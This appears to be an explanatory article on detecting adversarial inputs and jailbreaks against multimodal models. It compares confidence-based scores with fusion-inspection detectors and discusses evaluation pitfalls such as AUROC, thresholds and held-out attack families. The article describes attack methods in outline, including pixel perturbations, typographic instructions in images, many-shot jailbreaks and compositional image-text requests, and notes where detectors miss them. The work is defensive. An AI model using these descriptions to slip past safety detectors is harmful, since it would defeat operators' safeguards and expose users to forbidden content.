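# Detecting adversarial inputs to multimodal models: output confidence versus inspection of cross-modal fusion

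## Adversarial inputs and what a detector can observe

A multimodal model produces one output from more than one kind of input, usually an image and text. For example, a user uploads a photograph and types a question about it, and the model writes an answer. An adversarial input is one deliberately built or altered to make the model give a wrong or harmful output. A jailbreak is an adversarial input meant to get a safety-trained model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. A detector is a program that runs alongside the model and flags adversarial inputs so that the operator can refuse them or pass them to a person.

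Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) believed their paper, *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, was the first study of adversarial examples against models that combine vision and language. They slightly altered photographs to make captioning and question-answering models give answers the researchers had chosen, with a success rate above 90%. The literature is now large, but most of it concerns images or video. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated 65 works, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

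### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a multimodal model receives a photograph of a red mug and the question "What colour is the mug? Answer in one word." An image encoder first cuts the photograph into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example of a patch size; a picture 224 pixels on a side then yields 196 patches. By the encoder's last layer, each patch's vector also carries information about the rest of the picture.

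The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because it works on word vectors with a format of their own. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used about the simplest translator possible in their open model, LLaVA. One learned matrix $W$ multiplies the encoder's output $Z_v$:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The result is a sequence of visual tokens. A token is a language model's unit of input and output, normally a word or a piece of one. Each visual token is a vector of the same length as the vector for a word. From here on, the picture and the question form a single sequence.

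Newer open models have kept this layout. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges four neighbouring patch vectors into one visual token, and a second route that sends features from three depths of the image encoder straight into the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 was trained natively on mixed text, images and video, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a vision encoder still feeds visual tokens into the text stream. *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL and finds that they differ in their encoders, their connectors and how they build visual tokens, so a detector fitted to one model can't be assumed to work unchanged on another. Outsiders can't easily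 check how far the leading closed models share the layout.

The language model combines the image and the question through attention, the mechanism by which each position in the sequence draws information from other positions, using weights the model computes for each input. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) traced this flow by blocking attention between chosen positions, layer by layer. In the lower layers, general information from the whole image moves into the positions of the question's words. Information about the parts of the image that matter for the answer moves there next. In the upper layers, the combined result moves from the question to the last position in the sequence, where the model makes its prediction. Fusion is this combining of information from different modalities into one prediction. It is spread over many layers, so there is no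 single fusion module for a detector to inspect.

At the last position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $x_1, \dots, x_L$, given image $I$ and question $Q$, is the product of the steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid I,Q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid I,Q,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

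Much detection work concentrates on the first factor. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, built a detector called FlowGuard on the first-token distribution, arguing that the start of a reply strongly reflects whether the model will refuse, comply or deflect. This is reasonable for jailbreaks but weaker for factual questions. In the reply "The mug is red", for example, high first-token confidence applies only to the word "The".

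### Models that only score a match

CLIP-type models output a similarity score instead of a written answer. CLIP itself, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has an image encoder and a text encoder that run separately. Each produces one vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raised this score for matching images and captions and lowered it for all other combinations in a batch of 32,768 pairs.

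To classify a picture with CLIP, a user supplies candidate captions such as "A photo of a mug" and "A photo of a teapot". CLIP scales the similarity between the picture and each caption, then turns the results into probabilities over the candidates. CLIP's developers capped the scaling factor at 100, and at that value similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 become probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. CLIP can therefore assign a very high probability to a caption that matches the picture only slightly better than the other, and the probabilities add up to one even if neither caption fits.

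CLIP combines its image and text inputs only by computing the similarity of their embeddings. It therefore has no joint attention to inspect, and a detector has to work from the similarities. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so an attacker who has only that public encoder already has the first stage of LLaVA's image processing.

### Where the attacker makes the change

Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal: wrong answers, forbidden content, control over the model's instructions, or a model corrupted during training. For building a detector, it is more useful to sort attacks by where the attacker makes the change, because that determines where traces can appear.

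In a pixel perturbation attack, the attacker uses optimisation to find small changes to an image's pixel values. The attack may be untargeted, aiming for any wrong answer, or targeted, aiming for one particular answer. Researchers limit the changes with a budget, most often a cap on the change to any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Each pixel's red, green and blue values are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range. However, the attacker may change every value by the full 8, and a 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 values.

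Other studies limit a different quantity. Xu and colleagues capped the root-mean-square change at 20, which lets individual pixels change much more, so anyone comparing detection results should check the limits first. In one of their altered photographs, the captioning model still located the plates correctly but labelled every one "a window on a building". Their attacks worked less well when the target answer did not suit the question, which suggests that the text can counteract a tampered image.

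An attacker can put instructions in an image as visible text instead of hiding a signal in the pixels. For example, a photograph of a mug might include the printed instruction "call this a teapot", and a model that reads text in images may follow it as if the user had typed it. FigStep, a jailbreak in Yeon and colleagues' tests, renders forbidden instructions as an image. These attacks have no limit on how much the pixels can change, and a person looking at the picture would notice the text at once.

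Text-only jailbreaks do not alter the image. For example, if an operator has forbidden a model to reveal the endings of novels, a user might fill the prompt with dozens of invented exchanges in which an assistant reveals them, and then ask for another ending. Multimodal models inherit this weakness from the language models they contain.

A compositional attack splits a harmful request between image and text so that each part looks harmless alone. Under the same rule about novels, the image could be a book's cover and the text "How does this one end?" The request for a particular novel's ending appears only when the two are combined. Zhang, Li and Lu (2026), in *CrossGuard*, call such attacks implicit and attribute the limited research on them largely to a shortage of good examples. The image and text can both be ordinary, as here, or the attacker can optimise one or both.

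Yeon and colleagues ran nine attacks against LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, with no defence in place. On requests from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, asking for the harmful content without an attack worked 38% of the time. The three text-only attacks succeeded in 52% to 58% of attempts, the two pixel attacks in 51% and 56%, and the typographic attack FigStep in 84%. The three attacks that used both modalities succeeded most often, in 87% to 96% of attempts, and they are also the hardest to catch by checking either input alone. A newer model with more safety training might well give lower figures, and perhaps a different order.

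### What a detector can read, and with what access

| What the detector reads | What it contains | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The pixels and the text as they arrive | Text-only API |
| Answer | The text the model writes | Text-only API |
| Token probabilities | How the model spreads its bets over possible next tokens | API with log-probabilities |
| Attention and hidden states | The weights between positions, and the vectors at each layer | Open weights |

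An API (the interface through which customers send requests to a hosted model) may return only text. Some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, though often only for the few most likely tokens. Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard in this setting on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and had to approximate their numbers from the truncated list. A company that runs its own model can observe everything in the table, regardless of what its API returns to customers.

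A detector can study fusion without access to the model's internals. FlowGuard, for example, runs the model three times, with the text alone, with the image and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and with both inputs together, and then compares the three first-token distributions. Even if an API returns only text, a defender can repeat the question without the image and compare the two answers, although a difference in wording is a much cruder signal. Attention maps do require access to the internals, and some recent models produce fewer of them. The Qwen3.5 models in *Ovis-Embedding* have three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention. Linear attention avoids computing the complete table of weights between positions, so a detector that relies on these tables can use only a quarter of the layers.

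Attackers, like defenders, differ in how much access they have to a model. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely, from a black-box attacker, who can only use it as a customer would. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who has partial knowledge, for example of the image encoder. Of the 65 works they cover, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 mix the levels. An attacker and a defender can have very different access to the same model, but both have full access if its weights are published.

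A detector classifies an input as adversarial or not without changing the input or the model. Purification changes the input, for instance by smoothing, compressing or regenerating every image before the model processes it, to try to remove any perturbation. Adversarial training changes the model by including attacked examples in its training data. According to Jain and colleagues, this mostly strengthens the encoders against bounded perturbations, and it is hard to see how it would help with the book cover.

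Purification and detection overlap. Feature squeezing, an older method from image classification, reduces an image's colour depth or smooths it and flags the input if the model's prediction changes. CIDER, a defence for multimodal models, compares each image with a denoised copy. Such methods can reduce accuracy for ordinary users. When Yeon and colleagues ran CIDER on VizWiz, a set of questions about low-quality photographs, accuracy fell from 56% to 35%. They attribute the loss to artefacts of the reconstruction.

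### Probability, entropy and divergence

Detectors that use token probabilities mostly build on three quantities. The softmax probability converts the model's raw scores $z_i$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The highest $p_i$ is the simplest confidence score, meaning a number computed from the model's output and read as how sure the model is. Shannon entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

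$$H(P)=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions, and measures how badly $Q$ serves as a stand-in for $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical, it changes if they are swapped, and it grows without limit as the probability $Q$ assigns to a token that is likely under $P$ approaches zero.

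Back to the mug, and suppose the vocabulary holds only "red", "blue" and "green". With image and question together the model's raw scores are 2.08, 0 and 0. Exponentiation gives roughly 8, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The confidence score is 0.8 and the entropy 0.92 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three tokens. Now run the question without the image, and consider two possible results:

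| Text-only prediction (red, blue, green) | Joint confidence | Joint entropy | Divergence of joint from text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.92 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.92 bits | 2.10 bits |

In the first row, the text already favoured "red" and the image strengthened that prediction. In the second, the text strongly favoured "blue" and the image reversed the prediction. The joint output is the same in both rows, so a detector that uses only that output cannot distinguish them. A detector that compares the runs finds a divergence more than seven times as large in the second row. This larger divergence does not establish an attack, because images are supposed to change the prediction. The same pattern could occur if a user mistakenly asked about "the blue mug" and attached a photograph of a red one.

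A detector can look for signs of an attack in the model's confidence or in how the model combined its inputs. Yeon and colleagues argue firmly for the second approach because multimodal jailbreaks often yield fluent, high-probability output. Checking confidence takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes it anyway, whereas FlowGuard needs three runs. The two approaches also overlap. One of FlowGuard's four measurements is the average entropy of the text-only and image-only predictions minus the entropy of the joint prediction, so it reflects the model's confidence as well as fusion. If FlowGuard's detection depends mostly on that measurement, then part of the apparent benefit of inspecting fusion comes simply from measuring uncertainty.

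## Setting up the test: labels, thresholds and metrics

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. To test one, a developer gathers adversarial and benign inputs, labels them, sets the threshold and counts how often the flags match the labels. A different choice at any of these steps can make the same detector look nearly perfect or useless.

### What counts as a positive

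A positive is an input the detector should flag. Some researchers count every input an attacker altered as positive, some count inputs that make the model produce harmful content, and others count inputs the model answers wrongly. The table applies all three definitions to five invented inputs, using the red mug and the rule against revealing the endings of novels.

| Input and reply | Suspicion score | Altered by an attacker | Forbidden output | Wrong answer |
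|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed photograph of the mug; the model answers "blue" | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blurred but genuine photograph of the mug; the model answers "brown" | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Perturbed photograph of the mug; the model answers "red" | 0.6 | Yes | No | No |
| Disguised request for a novel's ending; the model refuses | 0.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Plain request for a novel's ending; the model reveals it | 0.2 | No | Yes | No |

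AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If wrong answers are the positives, the AUROC here is 1, because both wrong answers score higher than the other three inputs. If altered inputs are the positives, four of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67. If forbidden outputs are the positives, the AUROC is 0. A detector that flags low confidence could easily produce scores like these, since a model may have low confidence about a blurred photograph and high confidence about how a famous novel ends. Its AUROC for wrong answers is therefore not comparable with another detector's AUROC for jailbreaks.

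The choice of label also affects published results. JailGuard perturbs an input several times and flags it if the model's replies diverge. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), this detector scored an AUROC of 0.44 on Qwen2.5-VL, worse than guessing, partly because the model refused some attacks under almost every perturbation. The replies agreed, so JailGuard raised no alarm, and the benchmark recorded a miss even though the model had produced nothing harmful. Other prompts jailbroke the model every time, which also made the replies agree, and those misses were real failures.

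*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides inputs into safe, unsafe and attacked. An unsafe input is a harmful question stated plainly, and an attacked input is a jailbreak built from such a question. The paper's tests compare safe inputs with attacked ones, whereas Yeon and colleagues also count plain harmful requests as positives. FlowGuard's AUROC is about 0.97 on those plain requests and 0.90 to 0.95 on the nine attacks, so including the plain requests raises its average.

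### Rates, precision and F1

Once the threshold is fixed, every input falls into one of four groups. Let $TP$ be the number of adversarial inputs that the detector flags and $FN$ the number that it misses, and let $FP$ and $TN$ be the numbers of benign inputs that it flags and passes. Then:

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

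The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

F1 can be high even when a detector flags too many benign inputs. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. In the contrastive-scoring experiments, a simple baseline that applied a clustering method to the outputs of a general image–text encoder scored an F1 of 0.72. It caught 97% of the malicious inputs but also flagged 73% of the benign ones. A logistic classifier using the same encoder had a slightly better AUROC, 0.62 against 0.60, but an F1 of only 0.48.

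### Why two detectors with the same AUROC can behave differently

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against FPR as the threshold varies, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold. It therefore gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 100%, even though an operator might tolerate an FPR of 1% and would never run a detector at 60%.

Suppose detector A ranks 80% of attacks above every benign input and the other 20% below all of them. Detector B ranks every attack above 80% of the benign inputs and below the other 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, because AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen benign input.

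| | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% FPR | Detection rate at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Detector B | 0.8 | 0% | 100% |

B detects no attacks at 1% FPR because any threshold low enough to flag an attack also flags the highest-scoring 20% of benign inputs. Few operators can accept that many false alarms, though those who can might prefer B. A test should therefore also report the detection rate at a fixed low FPR, commonly 1%.

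*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a second paper on LoD, the detector of Liang and colleagues, reports results much like detector B's. One of its test attacks, MML, hides a harmful request behind a decoding puzzle split across image and text. Against MML, LoD had AUROCs of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88 on three models and F1 scores of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% FPR was zero on all three.

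A detector can have a high AUROC and F1 yet catch no attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, if more than 1% of benign inputs outscore every attack. On LLaVA, in a nearly identical setup, Liang and colleagues found that the MML attacks all scored between 0.44 and 0.54, while benign questions from the same source reached 0.75. An AUROC of 0.96 means that about 4% of benign inputs outscored a typical attack. Because the attacks fall in such a narrow band, a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms lies above all of them. The high F1 came from a much lower threshold. With 400 attacks and 400 benign inputs, LoD would get an F1 of 0.955 by catching every attack and flagging about 9% of the benign questions.

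The contrastive-scoring paper infers from AUROCs approaching 0.99 that its detectors would still catch most attacks at a strict threshold. That is plausible, but the detection rate at that threshold has to be measured directly because AUROC doesn't determine it. The paper's best detector on LLaVA has an AUROC of 0.986. With that AUROC, 1.4% of benign inputs could in principle score higher than every attack, and the detection rate at 1% FPR would then be zero.

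### Attack success rate with the defence on

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that end in the outcome the attacker wants. When Yeon and colleagues measure it with FlowGuard switched on, a flagged attempt counts as safe because the model never generates a reply. A detector that flagged every input would have a perfect ASR of zero, but it would also block every legitimate input. An ASR measured with a defence in place therefore can't be interpreted without the false positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold.

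ASR also depends on how vulnerable the model was to begin with. If $D$ is the detection rate among attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, then:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{with detector}}=\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}\times(1-D)$$

On MM-SafetyBench requests, FlowGuard cut the success rate of VAJM, a pixel attack, from 51% to 6.1%, and that of UMK, which optimises image and text jointly, from 96% to 8.7%. VAJM ended with the lower success rate, but FlowGuard blocked a smaller share of the VAJM attempts that would have worked (about 88%, compared with about 91% for UMK). For the many-shot text jailbreak, whose success rate fell from 58% to 14%, the share blocked was only about 76%. Comparisons of detectors across different models should use these shares rather than the final success rates, because a model that refuses more by itself lowers the final rate and makes any detector attached to it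 look better.

The test also needs a label for whether each reply is harmful. Yeon and colleagues relied on benchmark annotations and policy categories, with automatic rules where necessary. They checked 100 replies by hand, and the human and automated results agreed on 96. That is good agreement, but several defences in their results differ by only two or three percentage points, so those differences deserve some caution.

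### When attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain about as many attacks as benign inputs. Real traffic doesn't. Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 2%. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are benign. The detector catches 900 attacks and wrongly flags 19,980 benign inputs, so the precision is:

$$\frac{900}{900+19{,}980}\approx 4.3\%$$

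More than 95% of alarms are false. The same detector would have a precision of 98% on a balanced test set, because half the inputs would be attacks. For half the alarms to be real at this attack rate, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Detection rate, FPR and AUROC do not depend on the ratio of attacks to benign inputs, provided the attacks and benign inputs stay the same. Precision and F1 do, so a precision figure from a balanced benchmark can't be applied to a deployed system. The attack rate differs between systems and operators often don't know it, so it makes sense to calculate precision for several plausible rates, perhaps one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand.

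The tolerable FPR depends on what happens after an alarm. A rate of 2% may be acceptable if the system only runs a slower second check. But if the system refuses the request, at that rate it will wrongly refuse someone who asks 50 harmless questions a day about once a day.

### Setting the threshold on held-out benign data

Developers usually set a threshold by running the detector on benign inputs that weren't used to fit it and picking a percentile of their scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 1% of similar benign inputs. This procedure needs no examples of attacks, which is an advantage because developers can't collect attacks that don't exist yet.

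Setting the threshold requires many benign inputs. The LoD experiments used about 100 held-out questions and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of their scores. This threshold is meant to flag about 10% of similar inputs, but with only 100 questions the true rate could easily be between about 6% and 18%. A threshold meant to flag 1% would depend on the one or two highest scores in the sample. To claim with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 benign inputs with no false alarms, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. To claim that it is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000.

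How closely the benign examples used to set a threshold resemble the inputs the detector will see matters as much as how many there are. Liang and colleagues first set LoD's thresholds with a benign dataset called MOAT, which gave a threshold of 0.075 for LLaVA. Later LoD experiments used held-out questions from MM-Vet2, a set of demanding questions about images, and the threshold more than tripled, to 0.253. The average MM-Vet2 question scored 0.107 on LLaVA, above the highest score in MOAT, and the average was also above MOAT's highest score on the other two models. A threshold that produced no false alarms on MOAT would still have flagged many harmless MM-Vet2 questions.

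The contrastive-scoring paper shows another form of the same problem. Each detector's threshold is chosen on a held-out part of the training data to maximise a mix of balanced accuracy and F1, and the detector is then tested on data from largely different sources. MCD, the detector with the highest AUROC on LLaVA, caught 97% of malicious inputs but flagged 15% of benign ones on average over 20 runs. If one input in a thousand were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 150 would be real. It is right to set the threshold without using the test data, but a developer of a deployed system would want to reset it on benign inputs from that system.

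Yeon and colleagues varied FlowGuard's threshold and reported both sides of the trade-off. The contamination setting in the table is the share of benign training inputs that the detector should treat as outliers.

| Contamination setting | FPR | ASR with FlowGuard on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.8% | 7.8% |
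| Automatic | 2.4% | 8.2% |

Going from the strictest setting to the loosest roughly halves the attack success rate. Without a defence, these attacks succeed about 67% of the time on average, so the strictest setting blocks roughly 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the loosest about 88%. If all attacks trigger alarms at those rates and one input in a thousand is an attack, about 44% of alarms would be real at the strictest setting and less than 1% at the loosest, so most operators would surely choose the strictest.

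The automatic setting is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. It has less than half the FPR of the 0.05 setting and a lower ASR, but moving a threshold along one fixed set of scores can't reduce both at once. Yeon and colleagues present this as a better trade-off. If the improvement is real, something other than the threshold must have differed between the runs.

### Choosing the benign inputs

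A detector can have a low FPR on easy questions and a high one on everything else. Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard on three kinds of benign input, and the choice is a good template:

- VQAv2 has ordinary questions about ordinary photographs. They used 10,000 of its image–question pairs to fit the detector and others to test it, so it measures false alarms on familiar material.
- VizWiz has photographs taken by blind people, many of them blurred, badly framed or partly blocked. A detector that treats anything unusual as an attack will fail here.
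- MOSSBench has harmless questions that sound dangerous. It catches detectors that react to sensitive words.

The results for each set should be reported side by side, because an average can hide a high FPR on one of them. FlowGuard's headline FPR of 2.4% pools all three sets. The separate results are accuracies, which fall by less than the FPR because blocking a question the model would have got wrong doesn't lower accuracy. On VizWiz, FlowGuard reduced accuracy from 56.2% to 53.8%. If it flagged questions regardless of whether the model would have answered correctly, that drop of 2.4 points corresponds to an FPR of a little over 4%.

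A one-class detector learns from benign inputs alone and flags whatever lies outside their usual range, so its main risk is flagging unfamiliar benign inputs. The contrastive-scoring experiments fitted one such detector, JailDAM, to MM-Vet questions. It separated other MM-Vet questions from attacks with an AUROC of 0.91. When the researchers added medical images and plain text instructions to the benign test inputs, AUROC fell to 0.71 and precision fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The medical questions had a higher average anomaly score than the attacks. Adding benign inputs could by itself explain some of the fall in precision, but AUROC doesn't depend on their number, so its fall shows that the detector became worse at separating attacks from benign inputs.

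JailDAM's original test was also rather easy. A detector that simply measured distance from the benign examples in LLaVA's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.99. When all the benign inputs come from one dataset and the attacks come from others, a detector can do well by recognising the dataset.

Changing the benign set can completely change the result. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that LoD caught 100% of MML attacks at 1% FPR on all three models when the benign questions came from SEED-Bench. With MM-Vet2 instead, the detection rate fell to the 0% described earlier. The same substitution improved the results of HiddenDetect, a rival detector, whose average AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.68 to 0.82. An AUROC therefore describes a detector's performance on a particular pair of benign and adversarial sets, and a paper that names only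 the attack doesn't fully specify the test.

Paired prompts offer a further check. XSTest, which the contrastive-scoring experiments use, contains both harmless and harmful prompts. A related set, SGXSTest, pairs prompts that are almost identical in meaning but differ in whether they are harmful. A detector that separates such pairs can't be relying on topic or writing style.

### Holding out whole attack families

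If a developer randomly splits a collection of jailbreaks, training on 80% and testing on the rest, many test items will closely resemble training items. FigStep's images of printed instructions, for instance, often share a layout. A classifier could learn to recognise the layout and score almost perfectly, then miss attacks that look different. To estimate performance on new attacks, the developer has to exclude every example of at least one attack family from training and from the choice of features, layers and threshold.

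*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* uses JailbreakV-28K, a large collection of multimodal jailbreaks, to train and test detectors on different types of attack. The training data includes 550 examples of the types "LLM Transfer" (text jailbreaks reused against multimodal models) and "Query-Related" (harmful questions with matching images). The test data includes 150 examples of a third type, FigStep, and none of the first two. The benign examples also come from different sources. The detectors train on general instructions and MM-Vet questions, and the test uses XSTest, VizWiz and FigTxt, a set of text prompts.

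FigStep makes up only 150 of the 900 malicious test inputs, so a detector that missed all of it could still score 83% overall. Detection rates aren't reported separately for each attack family, but MCD's average of 97% on LLaVA leaves only about 25 misses. Even if every miss were a FigStep attack, MCD would have caught about 125 of the 150. That is decent evidence that it generalised to the new type, although it did so at a threshold that flagged 15% of benign inputs.

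A conventional classifier can fail badly on this kind of test. Yeon and colleagues trained a small neural network on FlowGuard's four measurements, using known attacks built on MM-SafetyBench. Its AUROC was 0.98 on that benchmark but 0.61 and 0.56 on two others. FlowGuard's own one-class detector, which saw no attacks in training, scored 0.92 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.88 and 0.89 on the other two. A test on MM-SafetyBench alone would have favored the classifier because it had trained on those attacks.

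Grouping attacks into families takes judgement. Two attacks with different names may both optimise pixels against the same image encoder, so holding out one while training on the other is a weak test. Holding out every attack that shares a mechanism, such as printing text in images, is safer. Even then, the people who made the attacks weren't trying to evade this detector.

A few leaked examples are enough to change the result. The contrastive-scoring experiments also included multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a series of harmless-looking requests gradually becomes harmful. Both of the paper's detectors failed to catch these attacks when trained without examples of them, but detection improved dramatically on a fixed test set of 100 once the training set included five to ten. This helps an operator who has just discovered a new attack and can retrain within the day. In a test, however, ten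 stray examples in the training set can make a detector appear ready for an attack it would otherwise have missed.

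## Detecting by output confidence

A confidence-based detector uses numbers that the model already produces while it answers. The developer picks a confidence score, records it on benign inputs and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, say 1%, fail. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, gives the rule for a score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\delta$, where 1 means that the detector flags the input:

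$$S(x;\delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x)\le\delta\\ 0 & \text{if } s(x)>\delta\end{cases}$$

The operator then decides what happens to a flagged input. The system can refuse it, ask for a better photograph, or defer by passing the input to a person or a slower check. The threshold normally flags only low confidence scores, because many benign inputs already score close to the maximum, leaving no room for an upper threshold above them.

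### Six scores and what they need

| Score | Formula | Least access that suffices | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_i p_i$ | Log-probability of the top token | None |
| Predictive entropy | $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ | All token probabilities; the top few give an estimate | None |
| Energy | $-T\ln\sum_i e^{z_i/T}$ | Raw scores | None |
| Perplexity | $\exp\big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\big)$ | Log-probability of every token in the text | None, or one run of a small language model |
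| Answer-span probability | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_i p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)$ | Log-probability of every answer token | None |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | Text only | A few more tokens |

High maximum probability, answer-span probability or stated confidence suggests that an input is clean, while high entropy, energy or perplexity suggests that it is adversarial. For the last three measures, the detector therefore flags inputs above the threshold.

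In the energy score, $T$ is a temperature, usually set to 1. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that at this value, energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. Energy retains information about the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax removes when it divides by that denominator.

In the earlier mug example, raw scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 gave a maximum probability of 0.80 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. Their exponentials add up to 10, so the energy is $-\ln 10$, or −2.30. The table adds two more sets of raw scores with the same maximum probability.

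| Raw scores | Probabilities | Maximum probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.92 bits | −2.30 |
| 5.08, 3, 3 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.92 bits | −5.30 |
| 2.08, 0.64, −2.30 | 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.78 bits | −2.30 |

Only energy separates the first two rows, and only entropy separates the first from the third. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example of the first case. An image classifier's maximum probability was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for one from a different dataset, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The paper explains that, at $T=1$, the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the highest raw score. A familiar image tends to lower the energy and raise the highest score, so the two partly cancel in the maximum probability.

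An outside developer usually can't compute energy, because the log-probabilities from an API are already normalized to sum to one as probabilities, so the formula gives zero for every input. The developer can still estimate entropy, but only roughly. With a vocabulary of 100,000, if the API returns the top few tokens and they cover 95% of the probability, the missing 5% could add between about 0.2 and 1 bit.

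Scores that average over a whole answer can hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. Suppose the model writes "The mug is red" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.50. The answer-span probability is 0.86 and the perplexity is 1.21. Both suggest confidence, though the model gave "red" a probability of only 0.50. Scoring only the word "red" fixes this but requires locating that word, which is easy for multiple-choice questions and hard for a paragraph.

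### Why low confidence was expected to reveal bad inputs

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested maximum softmax probability on image, text and speech models. The models were usually more confident when they were right. The score separated right from wrong classifications with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on photographs in 10 classes and 0.87 on photographs in 100 classes. It also detected unfamiliar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.95 when the 10-class model received photographs of scenes from another dataset.

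The digit classifier was overconfident, averaging 86% confidence in its wrong answers and 91% on images of random noise. Detection still worked, with an AUROC of 0.90 for the noise, because confidence in correctly read digits was higher still. A developer therefore has to learn the normal range from benign inputs and can't treat 91% as a 91% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the overconfidence to the exponential in softmax, which turns small leads into large ones. A lead of 3 in raw score makes one class about 20 times as probable as another. They also tried a score close to entropy, and its results were highly correlated with those of maximum probability, so the choice between the two probably matters little for ordinary classifiers.

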